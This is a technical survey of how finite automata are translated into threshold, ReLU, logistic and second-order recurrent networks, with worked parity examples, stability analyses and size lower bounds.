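# Translating finite automata into neural networks: what it proves about expressive power and network size

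## Finite automata, neural networks and two kinds of lower bound

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. A neural network is a system of simple numerical units, each of which applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Any finite automaton can be translated into a neural network that gives the same output on every string, which proves that the family of networks used in the translation can do whatever finite automata can do. The translation requires some number of neurons, layers or bits, and a separate group of proofs establishes how small that number can be.

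### Finite automata

The classic definition comes from Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. They wanted a more realistic model of a computer than the Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape, because in general nobody can say in advance how much tape a Turing machine will use. A finite automaton has five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q
- a finite set of symbols, the alphabet Σ
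- a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol
- an initial state, q₀
- a set F of accepting states

The automaton starts in q₀, reads the string from left to right, and accepts it if the last state belongs to F. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. Rabin and Scott's basic automaton is deterministic, meaning that it has one initial state and that the current state and symbol determine the next state. Some definitions allow a deterministic automaton to have no next state for some pairs of state and symbol. If the automaton reaches such a pair, it rejects the string.

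The parity automaton accepts a string of bits if it contains an odd number of 1s. It needs two states, "even" and "odd", and this is its whole transition table:

| Current state | Next state after reading 0 | Next state after reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even (initial) | even | odd |
| odd (accepting) | odd | even |

A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 flips it, so on the string 1011 the automaton passes through even, odd, odd, even, odd, and accepts. The automaton stores only one bit about the string, however long it is.

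Many simple sets of strings are not regular. Rabin and Scott give a test for regularity that they credit to Nerode. Two strings are equivalent if appending the same string to both always gives results that are both in the set or both outside it. The set is regular exactly when this relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes, and its smallest automaton has one state per class. Parity has two classes. The set of strings that consist of some a's followed by equally many b's has infinitely many. Appending bbb to aaa gives a string in this set, but appending bbb to aaaa does not, so aaa and aaaa are in different classes. The same argument applies to any two runs of a's of different lengths, so no finite automaton recognizes the set.

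### Neurons, recurrent networks and transformers

The oldest artificial neuron is the threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In symbols it computes H(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ), where the w's are weights, θ is the threshold, and H is the Heaviside function: H(z) = 1 if z > 0, and 0 otherwise. (Some authors set H(0) = 1. With inputs of 0 and 1 a small shift of the threshold absorbs the difference.)

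A single unit can compute each of the basic logical operations. For bits x and y, AND is H(x + y − 3/2), OR is H(x + y − 1/2), and NOT is H(1/2 − x). Every Boolean function (a function from bits to bits) is a combination of these three operations, so threshold networks can compute any Boolean function. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same three formulas to turn Boolean circuits into networks. The parity automaton updates its state by "exclusive or" (XOR), so the new state is 1 if exactly one of the old state and the input bit is 1. Three units compute XOR: one for OR, one for AND, and a third that fires when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off.

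Modern networks more often use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Unlike a threshold unit, a ReLU can output any non-negative number, so a single unit can store a count.

A recurrent network reads a string the way an automaton does, one symbol at a time, and carries a vector called the hidden state from each symbol to the next. In the simple recurrent network, also known as the Elman network, the update is

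hₜ = σ(U hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state after t symbols and xₜ is a vector representing the t-th symbol. U and V are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and σ applies the threshold function, the ReLU or another function to each entry. With threshold units, the hidden state is a list of D bits, which can take 2ᴰ values. Svete and Cotterell (2023) observe in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* that the network is therefore a finite automaton with at most 2ᴰ states.

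A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is a stack of layers, each of which turns a sequence of n vectors into another sequence of n vectors (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*). The input layer gives every position a vector that encodes its symbol and its place in the string. Each later layer first applies attention, which gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. (In a model that generates text, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions.) A small feed-forward network of ReLUs then processes each position separately. To accept or reject a string, an output unit reads the final vector at one position, usually the last. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, and the number of layers doesn't depend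 on the length of the string. On a string of ten thousand symbols, a simple recurrent network takes ten thousand sequential steps, while a transformer with twelve layers takes twelve. Letting the transformer write out intermediate symbols before it answers gives it more steps and greatly increases its expressive power.

### Two meanings of "lower bound"

Theorists use "lower bound" in two senses that are easy to mix up. Strobl and colleagues use it for results about what transformers can do, and "upper bound" for results about what they cannot do. Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024) use it the same way in *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*. They prove that recurrent networks can represent every distribution over strings that a probabilistic automaton (one whose transitions carry probabilities) defines, provided the number of bits per entry may grow in proportion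 to the string's length. In *Bounds on the Complexity of Recurrent Neural Network Implementations of Finite State Machines*, Horne and Hush use "lower bound" for the minimum number of neurons that networks of a certain form need to be able to implement every automaton with m states.

Parity has one statement of each kind, and both proofs are short. Take a simple recurrent network with two threshold units, a and c, which both start at 0 and follow the rules

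aₜ = H(aₜ₋₁ − cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1/2)

cₜ = H(aₜ₋₁ − cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 3/2)

The difference a − c is the parity of the string so far. Suppose this holds before the next bit, xₜ, arrives. Then aₜ₋₁ − cₜ₋₁ + xₜ equals 0, 1 or 2. At 0 neither unit fires, at 1 only a fires, and at 2 both fire, so the new difference is 0, 1 or 0 respectively, as XOR requires. An output unit that fires when a − c exceeds 1/2 therefore accepts exactly the strings, of any length, with an odd number of 1s. This gives a lower bound on expressivity, since it shows that simple recurrent networks with threshold units can compute at least parity.

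A single hidden unit cannot compute parity. It has only two values, so one must stand for "even" and the other for "odd". Under either assignment, the unit must keep its value on a 0 and flip it on a 1, which is XOR again. Suppose it fires when wh + vx > θ, where h is its old value and x is the new bit. It must stay off when h and x are both 0, so θ ≥ 0. It must fire when exactly one of them is 1, so w > θ and v > θ. Then w + v > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both are 1, where it should be off. This proves a lower bound on size, since every simple recurrent network of threshold units that computes parity must have at least two hidden units.

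So two units is the exact minimum. The two-unit network gives both a lower bound on what the networks can do and an upper bound on how large they have to be. Horne and Hush call their own constructions upper bounds for this reason.

Translation theorems and size lower bounds also differ in logical form. A translation theorem states that every automaton has a matching network, so a recipe for the weights is enough to prove it. A size lower bound states that for some automaton every matching network is large, so the proof has to rule out all smaller networks, including ones nobody has thought of. Svete and Cotterell prove both kinds of result in one paper. They show that threshold networks can represent every language model that a deterministic probabilistic automaton defines, and that some of these models require the number of neurons to grow in proportion to the number of states.

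Neither kind of theorem is about learning. Strobl and colleagues treat expressivity as a prerequisite for trainability, since training cannot find suitable weights if none exist. Even when such weights exist, training may not find them.

### Measures of size

Horne and Hush count neurons, while Svete and Cotterell count the entries in the hidden state, which is the network's width. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a layered threshold network by its depth (the number of layers) and its size (the total number of units). One can also count weights. A simple recurrent network with D hidden units has up to D² weights between those units alone. Another measure is precision, the number of bits used to store each number.

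A bound in one of these measures need not be a bound in another, as parity on strings of n bits shows. The recurrent network above needs only two hidden units but takes n steps in sequence, so it has depth n when unrolled. A feed-forward network can compute parity with a single hidden layer of n threshold units, each with n inputs. The k-th unit fires when the string contains at least k 1s. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units, subtracts the even-numbered ones, and fires if the result exceeds 1/2. The mathematician Stephen Kleene noted a similar tradeoff in 1951, observing that a net with at most 100 connections into each neuron can replace a neuron with a million, but needs many more neurons and two more time steps.

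Precision is the easiest measure to overlook. One ReLU with the update hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) counts the 1s in a string, which gives enough information to determine parity. But for a string of length n, the count takes about log₂ n bits to store, and no single threshold unit can decide whether it is odd. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives the extreme case, in which 11 neurons of unbounded precision simulate any Turing machine. The number of neurons is then a poor measure of the machine's size, because each neuron can store unlimited information. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar 1992 result, which assumes rational weights and unlimited computation time.

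For this reason Svete, Nowak and colleagues distinguish networks whose precision stays constant, grows with the logarithm of the string's length, or grows in proportion to the length. Logarithmic precision is a common choice for transformers because, with a constant number of bits, attention spread evenly over a long enough string gives each position a weight that rounds to zero. The network's own weights can also hold information. Horne and Hush cite threshold functions of n inputs that need a weight of order 2ⁿ or more, which takes about n bits to write down.

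Theorists usually state bounds up to a constant factor. A quantity is O(g(n)) if it is at most some constant times g(n) for all large n, and Ω(g(n)) if it is at least some positive constant times g(n) for all large n. It is Θ(g(n)) if both hold, which means it grows at the same rate as g(n). Horne and Hush show that O(√m) neurons suffice for any automaton with m states and binary inputs and outputs. If each neuron may have only two inputs, the bound becomes Θ(m), at least when the network stores the state in as few bits as possible. For a million states, ignoring constants, the first bound is a thousand neurons and the second is a million.

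### Origins

Neural networks came before finite automata. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled the nerve cell as an all-or-none device. It fires if enough excitatory connections were active a moment earlier, but any active inhibitory connection prevents it from firing. They asked how to calculate the behaviour of any given net, and how to find a net that behaves in a specified way. They solved both problems for nets "without circles", in which no chain of connections leads back to its start. One of their examples is a small net that reproduces the brief illusion of heat felt when a cold object briefly touches the skin.

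A net without loops responds only to a fixed stretch of the recent past, so it cannot track parity over strings of arbitrary length. Remembering anything earlier requires a loop. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, found the 1943 paper's treatment of nets with loops obscure and worked out the theory independently. His simplest example is a neuron connected to itself, which keeps firing forever once its input has fired. He defined "regular events", the origin of the term regular language, and proved that nerve nets can represent all of them and that finite automata can represent no other events. McCulloch-Pitts neurons can therefore do whatever any digital automaton can do. His memorandum appeared in print in 1956.

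*Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, a survey, credits the whole equivalence to McCulloch and Pitts, although Kleene had to rework the part about loops. There is stronger support for McCulloch and Pitts's influence on the idea of an automaton. Piccinini (2004) argues that the finite automaton grew out of refining and generalising their formalism, and Rabin and Scott name nerve nets as one of its first published forms.

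Later authors build on Marvin Minsky's version. According to *Minsky's neural automata* (2002), in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* Minsky builds gates, switches and counters from McCulloch-Pitts neurons, then proves that for every finite-state machine, some neural net simulates it. Svete and Cotterell trace the construction to his 1954 work. It uses one neuron for each pair of state and symbol, so it uses four for parity.

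## The basic construction: one neuron for each pair of state and symbol

Minsky's network has a neuron for each pair of state and symbol because one neuron per state is too few for this kind of network. Suppose a parity network has an "even" neuron and an "odd" neuron, exactly one of which is on at any time. The odd neuron must switch on in two cases: when the old state was odd and the new symbol is 0, and when the old state was even and the new symbol is 1. That is XOR, which no single threshold unit can compute. (The two-unit network for parity gets around this by storing the parity as the difference between its units.)

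Minsky's remedy in effect gives every state one copy per symbol. The automaton enters the copy (q, y) only when it moves to state q by reading y. Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, describe this as splitting the states. The two cases for "odd" now belong to two neurons, (odd, 0) and (odd, 1). Neuron (q, y) fires exactly when the current symbol is y and the previous state leads to q on y. This condition is an AND, which a threshold unit can compute.

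### The matrices for parity

Svete and Cotterell write the construction as a simple recurrent network, hₜ = H(U hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b). The hidden state hₜ is a one-hot encoding, a vector with a single 1 whose position names the item encoded. In this case the item is the pair of current state and symbol just read, so an automaton with n states and m symbols gives a vector of mn entries. The input xₜ is a one-hot encoding of the new symbol. The weights are as follows:

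- The recurrence matrix U has a 1 in row (q′, y′) and column (q, y) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading y′. The old symbol y makes no difference, so all copies of a state have the same column.
- The input matrix V has a 1 in row (q′, y′) and column y′ if at least one state moves to q′ on reading y′. All its other entries are 0.
- Every entry of b is −1.

For parity, U is a four-by-four matrix:

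| U | from (even, 0) | from (even, 1) | from (odd, 0) | from (odd, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to (even, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to (even, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| to (odd, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| to (odd, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

V has one column per symbol:

| V | symbol 0 | symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| to (even, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| to (even, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| to (odd, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| to (odd, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The bias is b = (−1, −1, −1, −1). The automaton starts in "even" before reading anything, but the initial vector must also encode a symbol. Any symbol works because the copies of a state have identical columns in U, so we can use h₀ = (1, 0, 0, 0), the code for (even, 0).

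Multiplying U by a one-hot vector picks out a single column, which marks every pair the automaton could reach next. Multiplying V by xₜ marks every pair that carries the new symbol. Only one pair has both marks. On the string 1, 0, 1 the network computes:

| Symbol | U hₜ₋₁ | V xₜ | U hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b | hₜ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (odd, 1) |
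| 0 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (odd, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (even, 1) |

An entry with both marks gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and fires. An entry with one mark gets 0 and an entry with none gets −1, so neither fires. To accept or reject, an output unit adds up the entries for all copies of accepting states and fires if the total exceeds 1/2. For parity, these are the third and fourth entries. Both are 0 after the network reads 101, so it rejects the string, which has two 1s. According to *Minsky's neural automata*, Minsky's 1967 version covers machines that produce output symbols and has one output unit for each symbol.

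### Why the simulation is exact

For every string y₁…y_T, the vector h_T is the one-hot encoding of (q_T, y_T), where q_T is the automaton's state after reading the whole string. The proof is by induction on the length T.

For T = 0 the claim holds because h₀ encodes the initial state, paired with an arbitrary symbol. This step relies on the automaton having a single initial state, which is one of the two conditions for determinism.

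Now suppose that h_{T−1} encodes q_{T−1} together with some symbol. Then U h_{T−1} is the column for q_{T−1}, which has a 1 at (q′, y′) exactly when the automaton moves from q_{T−1} to q′ on reading y′. The vector V x_T has a 1 only at pairs whose symbol is y_T. A neuron fires only if it has a 1 in both vectors, so the neurons that fire are the pairs (q′, y_T) for which the automaton moves from q_{T−1} to q′ on reading y_T. Because the automaton is deterministic, at most one such q′ exists, so at most one neuron fires, and it is the neuron for (q_T, y_T).

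If the automaton has no next state for the pair, no neuron fires. The hidden state is then all zeros and stays that way, since no later entry can exceed 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The network therefore rejects, as the automaton does.

The construction can fail if the automaton is nondeterministic. If a state has two possible next states on the same symbol, two neurons fire together, and U hₜ is the sum of two columns of U. Where both columns have a 1, the sum has a 2, so the neuron in that position gets 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 and fires even if its symbol has not arrived.

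### Replacing the threshold unit with a ReLU

The fourth column of the run contains only the values −1, 0 and 1. This is true for every deterministic automaton, because U hₜ₋₁ and V xₜ each contain only 0s and 1s. Each entry of their sum is therefore 0, 1 or 2, and the bias lowers it by 1. A ReLU maps −1, 0 and 1 to 0, 0 and 1, as the threshold function does. Svete and Cotterell point out that one can therefore replace the threshold function with a ReLU without changing any weights.

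The bias matters more with ReLUs than with threshold units. Threshold units behave the same for any bias greater than −2 and at most −1, but ReLUs need a bias of exactly −1. A bias of −3/2 would give the correct neuron the value 1/2 after the first symbol and 0 after the second, and the network would lose the state. ReLUs don't correct errors either. If the active entry is 0.99 instead of 1, the next active entry is 0.99 + 1 − 1 = 0.99. The construction works with ReLUs because all its numbers are whole.

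### Smooth units and accumulating errors

Gradient-based training needs units whose output changes smoothly with their input. The usual choice in the 1990s was the logistic function g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 without ever reaching either. A neuron that should be off therefore still outputs a small positive value, which the recurrence feeds back into the network at the next step. Over a long string, such errors could add up until the network can no longer distinguish one state from another. Carrasco and colleagues describe this in trained networks, which often behave like the right automaton on strings about as long as the training strings. On longer strings, the clusters of hidden vectors that represent different states blur and eventually merge.

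*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1994) showed how to choose weights that prevent this on strings of any length. It uses second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a neuron's output and an input entry. The product of two bits is their AND, so the network doesn't need a separate neuron for each pair of state and symbol. An automaton with n states requires n + 1 neurons, one per state and one for the output.

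All the weights are 0, r or −r, where r is a positive number that Omlin and Giles call the rule strength. Suppose the automaton moves from state j to state i on symbol k. The weight from neuron j to neuron i under that symbol is then r, which switches neuron i on. If i and j differ, the weight from neuron j to itself under that symbol is −r, which helps to switch neuron j off. A third weight, to the output neuron, is r if state i is accepting and −r if it isn't. Every neuron has a bias of −r/2. Each transition sets at most three weights, so the network has at most 3mn nonzero weights, or O(mn). In Minsky's construction, the matrix U alone can contain m²n ones, since it has mn columns with up to m ones each.

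The stability argument is easiest to follow for a neuron that only has to hold its own value. If its output is x, its next output is g(r(x − 1/2)). When r is at most 4, repeated updates move every starting value toward 1/2, so the output no longer shows whether the neuron started on or off. When r is greater than 4, 1/2 becomes unstable and two stable values appear, one on each side of it. For r = 6, they are about 0.07 and 0.93. A neuron that starts at 1 drifts down to about 0.93 and stays there however long the string is.

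In a whole network, a neuron can receive small outputs from many neurons that should be off. If it receives n of them, each must stay below about 1/(2n) to keep the total below the threshold. Larger automata therefore need a larger r, but not by much, because the lower stable value shrinks exponentially as r grows. Omlin and Giles find that the permitted number of states grows exponentially with r.

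Omlin and Giles tested the method on a random automaton with 100 states and two symbols, using 1,000 random strings of length 1,000. The network made no errors once the strength r exceeded 6.3, while their analysis guarantees correctness at 10.4. In the companion report, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1994), strengths of about 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 were enough for random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states, so size made almost no difference. That report's analysis gives a guaranteed value of 13.8 for 100 states. The guaranteed values are higher than the strengths needed in the tests because the analysis assumes the worst case, in which very many transitions on one symbol lead to the same state, and random automata rarely come close to that. Omlin and Giles also built extreme automata for which the strength did have to grow with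 the number of states.

An earlier method by Frasconi and colleagues, for ordinary first-order networks with smooth units, needs up to 2mn − m + 3n neurons for n states and m symbols. For 100 states and two symbols, that is up to 698 neurons, while the second-order network needs 101. The second-order network is smaller because it uses a more powerful kind of connection, so the comparison doesn't show that Minsky's first-order network is larger than necessary.

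### Minsky's network with smooth units

Carrasco and colleagues prove stability for the first-order network with split states, which is Minsky's own layout. They set every 1 in U and V to r and every bias to −3r/2. Then they look for two bands of values, a low band from 0 to ε₀ for neurons that should be off and a high band from ε₁ to 1 for the neuron that should be on. The network simulates the automaton on strings of every length if one update can never move a value out of its band. For the logistic function this comes down to two inequalities, with ε₀ < ε₁:

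g(r(ε₁ − 1/2)) ≥ ε₁

g(r(kε₀ − 1/2)) ≤ ε₀

Here k is the largest number of hidden neurons that feed into any one hidden or output neuron. The first inequality covers the worst case for the active neuron, where its signal comes from a single neuron at the bottom of the high band. The second covers the worst case for an inactive neuron, where it gets k signals from the top of the low band.

In the parity network, every neuron receives input from two hidden neurons, so k = 2. The smallest strength that satisfies both inequalities is r ≈ 7.18, with ε₀ ≈ 0.075 and ε₁ ≈ 0.966. With these weights, on the string 1, 0, 1, the correct neuron outputs 0.973, 0.968 and 0.966 in turn, and no other neuron's output exceeds 0.042. The correct neuron's output falls over these three symbols, but it can never fall below ε₁, however long the string is. The required strength grows more slowly than the logarithm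 of k, and for k = 10 it is 11.47.

These values are sufficient but often higher than necessary. Carrasco and colleagues generated random machines with 200 states, removed the useless states, and ran the networks on 200 random strings of length 2,000. When they required only that each output be on the correct side of 1/2, the first-order networks needed between 54 and 60 percent of the guaranteed strength. Smaller weights are useful for building known rules into a network and then training it further, because large weights push the logistic function into its flat regions, where gradients almost vanish.

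### Siegelmann's condition on the activation function

Other activation functions besides the logistic function also work. In *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata*, Siegelmann (1996) proves that networks can simulate every finite automaton using any activation function ρ that has different limits at minus and plus infinity. In between, ρ may rise and fall or even jump.

Her proof uses the fact that Minsky's neurons only ever have to handle the inputs −1, 0 and 1. It's enough to find a combination of ρ units that outputs 0, 0 and 1 on these inputs, and three units can do it:

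f(z) = w₀ + w₁ρ(b₁z + c₁) + w₂ρ(b₂z + c₂) + w₃ρ(b₃z + c₃)

The argument starts with the threshold units H(z + 1/2), H(z − 1/2) and H(−z − 1/2), whose outputs on −1, 0 and 1 are (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). These vectors are linearly independent, so weighted sums of the units can produce any three values at −1, 0 and 1. Replacing H with ρ, rescaled so that its limits are 0 and 1, and multiplying its inputs by a large constant brings each unit as close as desired to a threshold unit at the three points. Vectors close enough to linearly independent ones are also linearly independent, so some choice of weights gives exactly 0, 0 and 1.

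The next step of the recurrence can absorb the weighted sum into its own weights, so the network needs no extra layer. The network has 3mn neurons, three for each neuron in Minsky's construction, so a parity network has twelve. Siegelmann concludes that when only the power of a finite automaton is needed, one can choose the type of neuron to suit the hardware or the training software.

Her condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a ReLU works even though it has no finite limit at plus infinity. Unlike the stability results, her theorem makes the error exactly zero. This requires exact real-valued weights, and the theorem doesn't establish what happens if a computer rounds them. Carrasco and colleagues allow an error at every step and keep it bounded. They say their analysis would easily extend to bounded noise in the neurons. For unbounded noise, they cite a 1999 result by Maass and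 Sontag that recurrent networks with Gaussian noise cannot recognize all regular languages.

### What follows for expressivity and size

The construction proves that simple recurrent networks with threshold units can recognize every regular language. They can't recognize any others, because every such network is itself a finite automaton. Constant precision is enough for strings of any length, because each hidden entry takes one bit, the weights in U and V are 0 or 1, and no intermediate sum exceeds 2. With suitable output weights, the same layout also represents probabilities over strings. Svete and Cotterell consider it unlikely that training would find this layout, because trained networks tend to spread information over many entries instead of using one entry per item.

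The construction gives only an upper bound on size. Horne and Hush remark that network size was not the focus of Minsky's investigation. His number is not always the minimum, since two neurons are enough for parity. One-hot encoding uses very few of the available vectors. An automaton with 1,000 states and two symbols gets 2,000 neurons, although ten bits are enough to number its states. But a shorter code for the states would help only if the network could still compute the next code from the old one in a single step, so smaller networks need a different way of computing the transitions.

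## Assumptions about the automaton that make the translation simple

Minsky's proof assumes that the automaton has a single initial state and at most one next state for each pair of state and symbol. Other constructions and size bounds assume more, such as a next state for every pair, no moves that skip reading, a two-letter alphabet, no useless states, or as few states as possible. One can convert any finite automaton to satisfy any one of these assumptions. These conversions preserve the set of accepted strings, except that a two-letter alphabet requires rewriting each symbol as a string of bits. Some add only one state, but making an automaton deterministic can increase the number of states from 20 to a million.

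### Missing transitions and useless states

Svete and Cotterell allow a deterministic automaton to have missing transitions, but Baburin and Cotterell (2024), in *A Close Analysis of the Subset Construction*, do not. Minsky's network can handle missing transitions because its all-zero vector encodes no state. A network that stores the state in a shorter code may have no unused vector. If four states have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the zero vector encodes one of them, so a missing transition could put the network into one of the automaton's states.

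The usual way to handle missing transitions is to add a sink state, a rejecting state that receives all of them and leads only to itself. The extra state adds at most m neurons to Minsky's network, where m is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

A state is useless if no string leads to it from an initial state, or if no string leads from it to an accepting state. An automaton without useless states is called trim. An automaton can be trimmed by searching forward from the initial states and backward from the accepting states, then deleting every state that either search misses. This takes time proportional to the number of transitions. Minsky's network also works with useless states, so trimming before translation only saves neurons. Trimming matters more for lower bounds on network size, because an automaton with two useful states and a million unreachable ones needs no more neurons than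 the two-state automaton.

These two clean-up steps can conflict, because a sink state is itself useless. A deterministic automaton can be trim and have no gaps only if every string is the beginning of some accepted string. Parity satisfies this condition, but the language containing only the string ab does not.

### Moves that read no symbol

Some automata can also change state without reading a symbol. These empty moves make it easier to join small automata into larger ones, but an automaton may make several of them between two symbols, while a simple recurrent network updates once per symbol. A network that updates at most once per symbol works in real time.

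*Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015) points out that one can always remove empty moves without adding states. The construction uses, for each state q, the set of states that q can reach by empty moves alone, including q itself. In the new automaton, q moves to p on symbol y if any state in this set does so in the original, and q is accepting if the set contains an accepting state. The new automaton is often nondeterministic and can have as many as n² transitions per symbol for n states.

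The alternative is to keep the empty moves and give the network more updates. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, stores the set of possible current states as a vector of n bits. After each symbol, the network applies a matrix of empty moves up to n times. As written, this update replaces each active state with its successors, so a state can drop out of the set when it should stay. If the only empty move goes from p to q, the set {p} becomes {q} and then the empty set, when it should become {p, q}. Putting 1s on the diagonal of the matrix fixes this, because each state then also leads to itself. With that change, n − 1 updates are enough, because a shortest path between two states has at most n − 1 moves.

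Dhayalkar also tested networks with weights copied from random automata. The networks matched the automaton's answer on 99.4 percent of strings for automata with six states, and on 95.4 percent for automata with 20. An exact simulation would score 100 percent. The networks tracked the active states perfectly when Dhayalkar switched off the empty moves.

### Determinism and the subset construction

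Minsky's one-hot code has room for only one current state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same pair, and it accepts a string if at least one of its possible runs ends in an accepting state. The standard way to make it deterministic is the subset construction, whose states are sets of the old states:

1. Start with the set of all initial states.
2. For each set found so far and each symbol, collect every state that some member of the set can move to on that symbol. If the resulting set is new, add it to the list.
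3. Stop when no new sets appear. A set is accepting if it contains an accepting state.

Rabin and Scott's original version lists all 2ⁿ subsets, while the subset construction keeps only those that some string reaches.

A small version of a family that Baburin and Cotterell credit to Meyer and Fischer shows how the number of sets can explode. Take states 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is both initial and accepting. On the symbol a, the automaton moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to 0. On b, it either stays where it is or returns to 0. It therefore accepts a string if the number of a's since the start, or since some b, is a multiple of three. The subset construction gives seven states:

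| Set | Next set after a | Next set after b |
|---|---|---|
| {0} (initial, accepting) | {1} | {0} |
| {1} | {2} | {0, 1} |
| {2} | {0} | {0, 2} |
| {0, 1} (accepting) | {1, 2} | {0, 1} |
| {0, 2} (accepting) | {0, 1} | {0, 2} |
| {1, 2} | {0, 2} | {0, 1, 2} |
| {0, 1, 2} (accepting) | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 1, 2} |

No deterministic automaton for this language is smaller. For any two of these sets, some state r belongs to only one. If the automaton reads enough a's to move r to state 0, it accepts from one set and rejects from the other. With n states in the cycle instead of three, the same argument gives 2ⁿ − 1 sets. If state 0 has no move on b, the empty set is also reachable, which makes 2ⁿ sets.

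The subset construction produces at most 2ⁿ states, because a set of n states has only 2ⁿ subsets. *A Survey on Operational State Complexity* (2015) reports that Lupanov proved in 1963 that this bound is tight. However, automata with a one-letter alphabet never reach it, and the worst case for finite languages over a two-letter alphabet is Θ(2^(n/2)).

The blow-up is also hard to predict. Baburin and Cotterell prove that even a rough estimate of the smallest deterministic automaton's size, correct to within a polynomial, is PSPACE-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof converts any nondeterministic automaton A with n states into a larger one with 2(n + 1) states. The smallest deterministic equivalent of the larger automaton has three states if A accepts every string, and at least 2ⁿ states if it doesn't. A rough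 estimate would therefore be enough to decide whether A accepts every string, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Having several initial states is a mild form of nondeterminism. The first step of Minsky's induction then fails, because it requires h₀ to encode a single state. One could add a new initial state with copies of the old ones' outgoing transitions, but it might have several next states on the same symbol, so the subset construction would still be necessary. If the original transitions are deterministic, the set of possible current states never grows as the automaton reads. With two initial states, the construction therefore produces at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 sets for an automaton with n states, or 5,051 for 100 states. The number of sets can still grow exponentially, as Baburin and Cotterell note, but only when the number of initial states increases with n.

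### Several active neurons at once

The exponential cost comes from giving each set of states its own neurons. A network can instead store the set directly, with one active neuron for each state in it. Minsky's original weights don't allow this, because two active neurons can together push a third over its threshold before its symbol has arrived. A larger weight on the symbol prevents that. Multiply the input matrix V by n and set every bias to −n. The neuron for the pair (q′, y′) then receives

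c + n·s − n

where c is the number of active states that lead to q′ on y′, and s is 1 if y′ is the current symbol and 0 otherwise. Since c is at most n, the total is positive only if the symbol has arrived and at least one active state leads to q′. The initial vector may contain several 1s, so extra initial states cost nothing.

The network still has mn neurons. For the three-state example it has six, and after the string ab the neurons for (0, b) and (1, b) are both active. The network for the 20-state automaton in the same family has 40 neurons, compared with about two million in Minsky's network for the equivalent deterministic automaton.

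This version fails if a single ReLU replaces each threshold unit. An active ReLU would output c instead of 1, and these values could grow at every step with the number of possible runs. Using a pair of ReLUs for each unit avoids the problem, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals the threshold function for every whole number z. This doubles the number of neurons.

Ameloot and Van den Bussche use the same kind of balance between state and symbol in networks where no weight is negative. Their neurons fire when the weighted sum is at least 1. Suppose k neurons can signal a suitable previous state, and one input neuron signals the symbol. Each of the k neurons gets weight 1/(k + 1), and the input neuron gets k/(k + 1). The symbol alone gives k/(k + 1), as do all k state signals without the symbol, so neither reaches the threshold. The symbol plus a single state signal gives exactly 1. Their general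 formula also covers symbols represented by several input neurons firing together.

The translation requires three further assumptions about the automaton. Every state must be reachable. The initial state must not have a transition on the empty symbol, in which no input neuron is active, because nothing in the network can fire until some input arrives. No state may lead to itself, because the network's neurons have no connections to themselves. Replacing each such state with two copies that the automaton alternates between removes these loops and at most doubles the number of states.

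Their networks can't recognize every regular language exactly, because they start with all neurons off and have no way to detect that an input is absent. Any input that turns the output on will still do so if other input comes first. If the string 1 activates the output, 11 does too, so the networks can't compute parity. The modified Minsky network also has no negative weights between neurons, but it can compute parity because its initial vector marks where the string begins.

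The output of these positive networks also arrives one step late, and for some tasks this delay is unavoidable. Suppose the output should fire without delay when input neurons a and b are both active, or when c and d are. The weights from a and b must then add up to at least 1, and so must those from c and d. All four weights add up to at least 2, so either those from a and c or those from b and d also add up to at least 1, and the output fires when it shouldn't.

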